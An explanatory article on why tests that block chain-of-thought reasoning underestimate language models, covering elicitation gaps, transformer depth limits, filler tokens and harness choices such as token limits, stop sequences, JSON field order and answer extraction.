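# Why tests that block chain-of-thought reasoning underestimate language models

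## What is capability elicitation, and what does it mean to block a model's reasoning?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a language model to show what it can do. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Test scores depend on how the tester asks the questions as well as on the model. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering can make a large difference. A test that prevents this, on purpose or by accident, can give a low score to a model that would otherwise solve the same questions.

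### One problem, two prompts

A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and buy 6 more. How many apples are there now?

Suppose a tester gives a model this apple problem twice, first with the instruction "reply with the number only" and then with "work it out, then give the number". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same problem to illustrate the difference, though its prompts relied on solved examples instead of these instructions. The model gave 27 when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its steps first, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

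The text that the tester gives the model is the *prompt*. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are chunks of text, often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper, gives the example of "strawberry" split into "str", "aw" and "berry". A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written. Under the first instruction, the model has to answer immediately, whereas under the second it has already written the intermediate result 3 and can use it to produce the answer.

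Those intermediate steps are a *chain of thought*. *Answer-only prompting* is a format in which the model must give its final answer without writing any steps first. Here, blocking a model's reasoning means setting up a test so that the model cannot write a chain of thought before it answers. Testers can do this with an instruction, a tight limit on the length of the reply, or a setting that switches the reasoning off. This blocks only the written steps, and the model still does some internal computation for every token.

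In 2022, testers had to ask a model to write out its reasoning steps. Developers now sell *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked, and many have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off or adjusts how much the model does. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers test language models, points out that researchers writing in early 2023 had no such setting. By May 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had one.

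In *zero-shot* prompting, the model gets a question with no solved examples. In *few-shot* prompting, it gets a few solved examples first and tends to follow their pattern, so examples that show only answers can block reasoning without forbidding it. Wei and colleagues put a solved problem about tennis balls before the apple problem. One version of the prompt gave only "The answer is 11" as the solution, while the other included the sums that lead to 11. When the example gave only the answer, the model did the same for the apple problem.

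Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples are not essential. They added the phrase "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then sent everything back with a second short prompt that asked for the final answer. Their results for one OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002, on a set of arithmetic word problems named MultiArith cover all four combinations:

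| | Answer at once | Written steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Few-shot (8 examples) | 33.8% | 93.0% |

Every cell uses the same model and the same problems. The numbers for later models and other tasks are very different, and often much smaller.

### Capability and performance

To decide which of the four figures is the model's ability at arithmetic, it helps to separate performance from capability. *Performance* is what the model did in this test, and *capability* is what it can do under at least one way of asking.

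In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction for people, between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt it to machines in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating, or knows the material but panics and fails. Psychologists watch for both possibilities, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models watch almost only for the first, and readily treat a failure as proof that the ability is missing.

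The apples example closely matches one of their comparisons, in which a student may fail to solve a problem in her head and then succeed at once with pen and paper. An answer-only test is like a mental arithmetic exam. Measuring mental arithmetic is useful, as long as nobody reports the result as a measure of whether the student can do arithmetic.

Blocking a model's reasoning is only one way a test can hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models to compare "Every child has studied" with "Every child have studied" and to reply 1 or 2 for the better sentence. Hu and Frank also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results. The models did track the grammar, but having to state a judgment interfered with showing it.

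The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a conditional account of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, but "tried" is harder to apply. When a model obeys an instruction to reply with only a number and gets the number wrong, it is unclear whether it tried to solve the problem or tried to follow the instruction.

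"Under some way of asking" avoids that puzzle, at a price. Taken literally it lets in prompts that hand over the answer, and almost any model can solve a problem whose solution is sitting in the prompt. So the way of asking has to leave the work to the model. (People disagree about whether the extra performance from written steps counts as the model's own, though the steps in the apples example at least came from the model.)

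### The elicitation gap

Elicitation covers much more than a change of wording. The list in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, sampling several answers and choosing the best, and software that lets the model refine its work over many rounds. The *elicitation gap* is the amount that a given test leaves out:

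elicitation gap = best score obtained − score in the test at hand

Using the figures in the table, the elicitation gap is 93.0 − 17.7 = 75.3 percentage points for the zero-shot answer-only test, 59.2 points for the few-shot answer-only test, and 14.3 points for the zero-shot test with written steps. The gap therefore depends on the test and the set of tasks as well as the model.

On some tasks, writing out reasoning steps doesn't help. The same model scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, when it answered immediately, and 64.6% when it reasoned first. Elicitation means finding whichever method works best. Chain of thought is one candidate, but on this test the answer-only prompt did better.

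The weak point of the formula is the word "obtained". Nobody knows the best score that a model could reach, only the best that somebody has reached so far. Kojima and colleagues also report results for PaLM, a Google model, on grade-school maths problems. It scored 12.5% when it answered at once and 43.0% with the step-by-step phrase. With many sampled chains of thought and a vote on the final answer, it scored 70.1%. A tester who stopped at the phrase would have put the gap at 30.5 points, and one who went on to the vote would have put it at 57.6, with no change to the model in between. Measured gaps are, for this reason, usually too small. (There is an opposite risk. A tester who tries fifty prompts and keeps the highest score will partly be picking out luck, and should check the winning prompt on fresh questions.)

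Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation as aiming for the score that someone could reach with about as much extra work on the finished model as a motivated bad actor would put in. This gives testers a target, but the paper acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve a score, and it leaves open how much effort is enough.

Several small losses can combine into a large gap between what a model can do and what a test measures, even when no single choice in the test's design looks unreasonable. Gringras and Salahshoor work through an example in which nine features of a test each preserve 95% of what the model could do. If the losses are independent, 63% is left. If each feature preserves 90%, 39% is left. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, because one feature can make up for another.

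### What a failure can show

A model can solve such problems if at least one way of asking works, so one good demonstration is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot is harder, because that claim covers every way of asking, and no tester has tried them all. A failed test shows only that the way of asking it used did not bring out the ability.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made this point early, while experimenting with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, in the summer of 2020. When people posted examples of GPT-3 failing at a task, he often found that a better prompt fixed the problem. He wrote that sampling from a model "can prove the presence of knowledge" but not its absence (quoted in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 2020). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly argues that tests can establish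 lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

Kojima and colleagues' results contain a neat case that has nothing to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one answer-only prompt and 54.3% with another, which ended in the words "The answer is". Coin-flipping would score about 50%. A result of 12.7% on such questions cannot be a measure of what the model knew, and something about the first prompt must have kept it from giving a usable answer. (The 54.3% is hardly impressive either.)

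Such mistakes grow as other people repeat them. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small and cheap models, with no examples, no reasoning and no tools. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The study's results may be correct for the set-up it tested, but neither the abstract's conclusion nor the newspaper's version describes that set-up.

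*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single test can neither establish nor disprove a capacity. A model may pass by guessing, or because its training data included the question and answer. We can infer the capacity when the model succeeds repeatedly on questions that are new to it.

The rule about failures also has a limit, because if a defender of the model could blame every failure on the prompt, no test could count against an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly proposes that a failure leaves room for the ability only if a plausible explanation accounts for it better than the absence of the ability does. Failures on spelling questions about "strawberry" meet that standard, because a model that receives the word as three tokens has no direct access to its letters. The possibility that some other prompt would work is not enough, at least after serious people have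 tried many others.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 with a type of prompt other users had tried, which let the model answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions. He added three examples to help the model and reported every question he ran. GPT-3 still answered "Yo be real" to some meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis then reran some of the questions with another user's exact prompt. GPT-3 again answered "Yo be real" to the meaningful questions that had received that reply before, and it gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know". This is better evidence than a single failure, although two closely related prompts are still a small sample.

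Repeated failure to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the attempts differ more from one another. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it. After five independent failures, the odds in favour of the ability are 1 to 32, or about 3%. But if all five attempts share the same possible flaw, so that they succeed or fail together, the five failures count as only one, and the probability falls only to a third. If the ability appears only when the model can write out its steps, the tester will learn nothing about it from even a thousand different answer-only prompts.

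### Why the error matters more in safety testing

Someone choosing between two products mostly wants to know how each will perform in the set-up they plan to use. If that set-up demands instant answers, an answer-only test is appropriate, and a low score on it is useful information. But someone checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs to know how it performs in the set-up an attacker would choose, and an attacker has no reason to keep the reasoning switched off.

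In a safety test, under-elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so the error could be as large as the difference between one model and a considerably bigger one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a scenario in which a developer widely releases a model without much elicitation, somebody later discovers a new technique, and the model turns out to have been released without sufficient safeguards.

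## Why can written steps let a model solve what it cannot answer at once?

In an answer-only test, a model has to finish its calculation before it writes the first token of its answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send the text through a fixed stack of processing layers for each token they produce. Some calculations need more consecutive steps than one pass through these layers allows. Writing down an intermediate result gives the model another pass.

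### How a transformer produces one token

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text. Each layer updates every list by mixing in numbers from the lists of earlier tokens, an operation called *attention*, and then putting the result through a small neural network. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

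Each layer updates all the lists at the same time, because each update uses only numbers that the layer below has already produced. This makes transformers fast, but a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before can advance only as the numbers move up through the layers. OLMo 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, a larger one from Meta, has 80. A longer question gives each layer more lists to update, but it doesn't add layers. So the model may do billions of operations for a single token, while the longest run of operations that depend on one another stays the same length.

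Each time a model writes a token, the token joins the text and the model runs its whole stack of layers again to produce the next one. Suppose the model has worked out an intermediate result by layer 20. That result is available to later tokens only from layer 21 upwards, because attention in each layer draws on the layer directly below. If the model writes the result down, it re-enters as input to the first layer, so every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

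*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses the same idea to define a measure called *opaque serial depth*, which is the longest run of dependent calculations a system can do between one readable output and the next. If a test allows only a one-token answer, the model has to do all its work within that depth.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups stand in a row, in places 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 2. Someone swaps the cups two at a time:

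| Places swapped | Ball is now in place |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 |

Suppose a model gets the left-hand column and has to say where the ball ends up. If it may write the right-hand column as it goes, each entry is easy. It needs the last place it wrote, the next swap on the list, and one rule: if the swap mentions that place, write the other number in the swap, and otherwise write the same place again. Applying the 6,000th swap takes no more work than applying the sixth. (Finding the 6,000th swap may be harder. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses almost the same task, with five objects and random swaps, and includes a format with signposts that let a model find the next swap without relying on its position in the list.)

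If the model may write only the final place, it has to work through all of the swaps in a single pass through its layers. The obvious method handles one swap per layer, so a 32-layer model using it can track at most 32 swaps.

A better method combines swaps without knowing where the ball is. For example, "4 and 5" followed by "2 and 4" moves whatever is in place 5 to place 2, whatever is in 4 to 5, and whatever is in 2 to 4. One round of calculation can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, the next can combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 1,024 swaps take ten. But the model has to track all five places for every group, because the ball could be in any of them when the group starts.

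Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on lists of rearrangements like these and then examined their internal calculations. They found signs that the models grouped the rearrangements, and no evidence that the models simulated them one at a time. Some models also used a shortcut, working out early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements.

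Grouping lets a fixed number of layers handle much longer lists, but some lists are still too long. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses nearly the same example, finding where ball 5 ends up after a list of swaps. It shows that the same problem arises in following a chess game from a list of moves, working out the values of variables in a program, and tracking who holds what in a story. In the paper's experiments, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to combine rearrangements as the lists grew. A recurrent neural network, an older design that passes a running state from each token to the next, learned to do this with a single layer. A chain of thought also gives a transformer a running state, written as text.

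### The formal limits, and what written steps add

Computer scientists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations must be done one after another.

*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. Each gate may read any number of inputs and count them, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Enough processors working in parallel can solve these problems in a fixed time. *NC1* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

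Merrill and colleagues give a light switch as an example of a problem in TC0. To find out whether the light is on after a long series of flips, it is enough to count the flips and see whether the total is odd. The order of the flips makes no difference. With the cups, order matters. Grouping in pairs shows that the cups problem is in NC1, since the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that rearranging five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth circuit for the cups would make the two classes identical. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which the argument works.)

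In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that whatever a transformer computes in one pass lies within TC0. They assumed a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Together with Barrington's result, this means that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no setting of the model's weights will produce the right place for every list of swaps, however long, in an answer-only test of the cups.

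Li and colleagues obtained a tighter limit by assuming that the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real chips do. A single pass then falls within AC0, a smaller class whose gates cannot count. The cups problem is known to lie outside AC0, so this limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. By the same result, a single pass could not even determine whether the light switch ends up on or off once the list of flips was long enough.

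Several proofs show that written steps lift these limits. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed transformers of constant size that solve two basic maths tasks by writing out the derivation. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates with T written steps. At each step it writes the output of one gate, which it can then read at later steps.

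The number of steps matters a great deal, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input (about ten steps for a thousand swaps), the transformer gains little. They could not identify a single concrete reasoning problem that such a short chain would help with.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols in order and moves between a fixed set of states. The cups are a machine of this kind, with one state for each place the ball can be.
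- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

For a problem like the cups, a test that allows only a few words of reasoning may therefore be almost as restrictive as one that allows none. These proofs that steps help idealise the transformer somewhat, however. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume that it divides its attention evenly among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

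### Do trained models behave this way?

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved the task.

A model trained on written steps also sees many more correct results during training, which could also explain its advantage in that comparison. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another group of models to predict the running result at every position, but did not let them read their predictions back in. These models had the extra information and still did much worse than those with a chain of thought, so the gap came from feeding the results back in.

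*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many moves a model can track in one pass, using a variant of the problem with 60 possible arrangements. Without a chain, models with two layers kept the right arrangement for about 8 moves, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Making the list longer did not raise these limits. Four-layer models that wrote out each running result were right at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When filler or random tokens replaced those finished chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

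But the theorems concern what happens as problems grow without limit, and a benchmark question has a fixed length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out what a fixed number of layers can do with inputs of limited length. Its construction covers the cups and every other finite automaton, and it needs 32 layers for a list of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. So an 80-layer transformer could in principle follow any list of swaps a tester is likely to use, without writing down any steps.

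The theorems therefore don't predict the score on any given benchmark. They also don't explain why the model answered 27 to the apple problem, which takes one subtraction and one addition, a computation that a few dozen layers can easily do.

Even if a proof shows that some setting of the weights would work, training may not find it. He and colleagues tested models on a group of 60 rearrangements for which a one-pass method exists that works at every length. Without a chain of thought, their models got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128. A model would get the same score if it worked out the part of the answer that depends only on counting and guessed the rest.

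They also trained four-layer models to write down only some of the running results, so that each written step had to cover several moves. All of these models did no better than chance. The obstacle was probably the training rather than the number of layers, because models of the same depth could track about 30 moves in one pass when training supplied the running result at every position.

A model may score low on a multi-step problem when it must answer at once because the problem needs more layers than the model has, or because training never produced a method short enough to fit in those layers. Written steps help in both cases because each step requires only a small calculation that the model has learned. They should help most on questions with many steps that depend on earlier ones, and little on questions that require only counting or looking something up.

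### Is it the steps, or just the extra tokens?

Every extra token in a chain of thought lets the model do more computation, whatever the token is. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether the content of the steps matters. They used two large Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

In one test, the solved examples in the prompt had rows of dots in place of the reasoning. The model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the problem's equation before answering, and did about as well as when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues' account of depth explains why. A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it carries no result back to the model's first layer. If the model writes a row of dots after a list of swaps, it has no record of where the ball is.

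Wei and colleagues also tried examples that gave the answer before the reasoning, and these helped no more than the dots did. When the reasoning comes after the answer, the model cannot use it to produce the answer. If worked examples helped only by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge, the order should have mattered less.

A prompt that asked for only an equation before the answer helped on sets of problems that take one or two steps, but it didn't help much on GSM8K. The model apparently needed words to turn GSM8K's harder story problems into arithmetic.

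Dots between the question and the answer can sometimes help a model. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

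The dots work because 3SUM splits into parts that don't depend on one another. In one layer, each dot's list of numbers can store the sum of a different pair of strings. In the next layer, the model can check every pair against every remaining string. Dots allow more parallel computation but don't add depth, so a transformer with dots is still within TC0, and the formal limit on the cups still applies. Learning to use the dots was also hard. Pfau and colleagues had to train the model on worked solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts, because solutions in a more human style, where later steps depend on earlier ones, did not teach it to use the dots.

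Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks, but some later models benefit from it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that on a task that involves adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about letter positions, filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question had no such effect, as expected, since a token cannot draw on text that comes after it. So a tester who forbids written reasoning but allows filler before the answer will sometimes get a higher score than one who demands the answer immediately.

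On problems like the cups, the content of the chain still makes the larger difference. He and colleagues reworded their 60-arrangement problem as a series of turns of an object and gave it to Qwen3 models, a family of open reasoning models. On problems with four turns, Qwen3-32B found the right orientation 62% of the time when it had its full chain. When filler of the same length replaced the chain, no model in the family got above 3%.

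### The cost of a long chain

Every written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

*p*ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets all 20 steps of a problem right about 82% of the time, compared with about 36% at 95% accuracy. With 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a fully correct chain only about 37% of the time. To complete all 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, the model needs about 99.9% accuracy per step.

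In the cup puzzle, once the model writes down the wrong place for the ball, following the later swaps correctly still gives a wrong place, and only a second mistake can happen to correct it. In ordinary maths, a model may notice an error and go back, and some errors don't affect the final answer, so the formula can underestimate the chance of a correct answer.

The formula can also overestimate accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four turns, which implies about 89% per turn if each turn counts as one step. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% for eight turns, but the model scored 29%. For twelve turns it predicts 24%, but none of the Qwen3 models scored above 7.5%. The models evidently became less reliable per turn as the problems grew longer.

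Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers on GSM8K and found that in 46% of them the chain of thought was almost right, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error or one missing step. Written steps also take more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that running a model with a chain of thought takes about ten times as much computation as running it without one.

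Because of these errors, writing steps can lower a score. For example, a model might answer some type of question correctly 70% of the time in one pass and get 95% of its written steps right. If it never corrects a mistake, it will do worse with a chain of more than six steps than by answering at once.

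## Which features of a test stop a model from reasoning, and do studies report them?

A tester can block a model's written reasoning through the prompt, limits on the reply, the scoring method, or a setting of the model itself. Testers make most of these choices for ordinary reasons. One-letter replies take little compute and are easy to score, and a harness (the software that asks the questions and scores the answers) may have to score thousands of them. The block is usually visible in the transcripts, which record what the model received and wrote. Readers of a published study seldom see transcripts, so they depend on its methods section.

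### One question in four formats

Three pens cost £2. Mina buys 12 pens and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get: A) £4, B) £8, C) £12 or D) £18?

There are 12 ÷ 3 = 4 sets of pens, which cost 4 × £2 = £8, so the change is £12 and the answer is C. Each row of the table shows a way of asking this question that blocks these steps, and a small change that allows them.

| Format | What the tester adds to the question | A version that allows reasoning |
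|---|---|---|
| One-letter instruction | "Reply with one letter only." | "Work through the problem, then give the letter on the last line." |
| Answer-only examples | Solved questions, each followed only by a line such as "Answer: B" | The same questions with their working written out |
| Option scoring | The word "Answer:", after which the harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D | The model writes its working first, and the harness compares the probabilities afterwards |
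| Answer field first | A form with the fields "answer" and "reasoning", in that order | The same form with "reasoning" first |

In every format in the middle column, the model has to choose an option before it has written down that the pens cost £8.

### Instructions and examples

If a model obeys an instruction to answer with one letter, each of its replies is a single character. Some models ignore the instruction and write out steps anyway, so a tester should check the length of the replies as well as the wording of the prompt. Scoring is almost as simple when the prompt asks for the working first and the letter on the last line.

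Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured how a fixed reply format affects the scores of eight small open models. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of the 57-subject multiple-choice exam MMLU. On science and maths questions, the models averaged 43.6% when they had to reply in the form "Answer:" plus a letter, and 47.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. On humanities questions, they averaged 55.0% either way. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

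Examples that show only answers also stop a model from reasoning, even without an instruction to skip it, as in Wei and colleagues' tennis-ball prompt. In the transcripts, the replies have the same format as the example answers. To avoid this, the tester can add the working to the examples or leave the examples out.

Recent models may depend less on the examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced half of the tokens in worked maths examples with "XXX", and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models hardly changed in most settings. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step, so a clear instruction might outweigh answer-only examples too. This evidence is only indirect, because the examples originally contained full working.

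### Scoring by the probability of each option

In option scoring, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the harness records the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. The model never writes anything, so the record of each question contains only four probabilities. This method takes little compute and avoids errors in extracting answers from written replies. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the original MMLU software supports only this method.

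The letter that a model ranks highest at that moment is not always the answer it would reach in its own words. Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 replies and note which option the model meant. They then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well these notes agreed with option scoring, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 94.1 when the prompt demanded a fixed format and 74.7 when the model could reply as it liked.

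Option scoring can still work with a chain of thought. The model writes its reasoning, then the harness adds "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters.

### Length limits and stop sequences

An output limit caps how many tokens a model can write. If the limit is ten, a model that starts on the pen problem may get no further than "First, work out how many sets of three". The harness then finds no answer and scores the question wrong. In the transcripts, many replies break off mid-sentence at the same length. Testers can fix this by raising the limit until few replies reach it, and they should report how many still do.

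Even a fairly generous token limit cuts off some replies. Jo and colleagues gave five open reasoning models 4,096 tokens for each MMLU question, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies ended before the model had finished thinking. Most of those replies had become repetitive, so a higher limit would probably have saved only some of them. If all of them had reached the right answer, Qwen3-32B's score would have risen by about 2 percentage points and a small DeepSeek model's by about 5. Longer problems need more tokens than MMLU questions, and many tests allow fewer. Molfese and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 512.

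A stop sequence is a piece of text that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. Harnesses use them in few-shot tests because a model may otherwise answer the question and then write another one. If the stop sequence is a line break and the model puts each step on its own line, the reply to the pen problem ends after "12 ÷ 3 = 4". A scorer that takes the last number then records £4, which is option A.

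This fault is easier to miss than a reply cut off mid-sentence, because each reply ends neatly. The replies are one line long and contain a first step but no conclusion. Testers can avoid this by choosing a stop sequence that won't occur in the reasoning, such as the heading that introduces each new question.

### Output formats, and the dispute over them

Software that uses a model's replies often needs them in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label. If the "answer" field comes before the "reasoning" field, the reasoning comes too late to help, as happened when Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer.

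Someone skimming the transcripts could easily miss this problem, since every reply contains a paragraph of reasoning. The tester has to check whether the answer field comes before the reasoning field, and swap them if it does.

Researchers disagree about whether a strict format also harms reasoning in other ways. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free-form replies with three degrees of restriction:

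- In JSON mode, the model can produce only JSON.
- With format instructions, the prompt asks for a certain format, but nothing enforces it.
- In two-step conversion, the model answers in ordinary language and then puts its answer into the required format.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* reports a significant decline in reasoning under format restrictions. The exception was two-step conversion, which scored nearly the same as free-form replies for most models. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored slightly lower because it sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. A strict format could help on tasks that only require choosing a category. JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test, perhaps because it ruled out invalid choices.

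In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt challenged the claim's three sets of evaluations, which compared JSON mode with ordinary language. Kurt wrote the rebuttal for .txt, the company that develops Outlines, a software library that forces a model's output into a given structure. The rebuttal's evidence concerns Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* reports that .txt showed that this model's decline in performance came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of an "AI parser", a second model that picks the answer out of the reply.

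The company has a stake in the outcome, but Castillo also thought that the original study had major flaws. He found the rebuttal very compelling, though he wasn't fully satisfied. It gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect that Tam and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it doesn't show that strict formats are harmless for every model and task.

Testers can use two-step conversion without waiting for the dispute to be settled. The model reasons in free text, and a second short call converts its answer to the required format. Whichever side is right, a form that puts the answer field before the reasoning field is a poor choice, because the model has to answer before it can write out its reasoning.

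### A reasoning setting switched off

A tester can turn off a reasoning model's reasoning in the request, or leave it off without noticing. The model then starts its visible reply immediately. It may still write out steps there if the prompt allows them, but if the prompt tells it to answer with a single letter, it has nowhere to write them. When reasoning is on, the model reasons before the visible reply, so the same instruction blocks much less.

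The visible reply alone can't settle which setting the tester used, because a bare "C" may follow a thousand tokens of thinking or none. The tester has to look at the saved request, or at the separate record of thinking if the developer provides one. Where the setting was off by accident, the fix is to switch it on and run the test again. (Low effort settings, and reasoning that the harness drops between turns, can cause similar losses.)

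### When the scorer misreads the answer

A model can also reason freely, reach the right answer and still get no credit. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about deserts is C, "arid and parched". The model answered D when its output format was constrained. Without the constraint, it reasoned about low rainfall and concluded that the most probable answer "may be C". A human reader accepted that as C, but a scorer that searched for fixed phrases found no answer, and option scoring gave A.

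This kind of error can hide the whole benefit of reasoning. On all of MMLU-Redux, the phrase-matching scorer gave the eight models an average of 57.7% with the fixed reply format and 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning. It found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies and 0.6% of the fixed-format ones. When Molfese and colleagues instead used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, the averages were 58.0% with the fixed format and 60.3% with step-by-step reasoning.

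Jo and colleagues applied five answer-extraction rules to the replies of five reasoning models. The strictest rule searched for exact phrases such as "The answer is". Under this rule, Qwen3-8B scored higher on MMLU than Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family with four times as many parameters. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under the strictest rule and 89.6% under a rule that recognised more phrasings.

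They propose asking the model again instead of writing better rules, a method they call *Answer Regeneration*. The harness sends back the question and the full reasoning, adds "Answer:", and takes the short reply. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. In the 300 disagreements they checked between the two methods, people agreed with the regenerated answer far more often.

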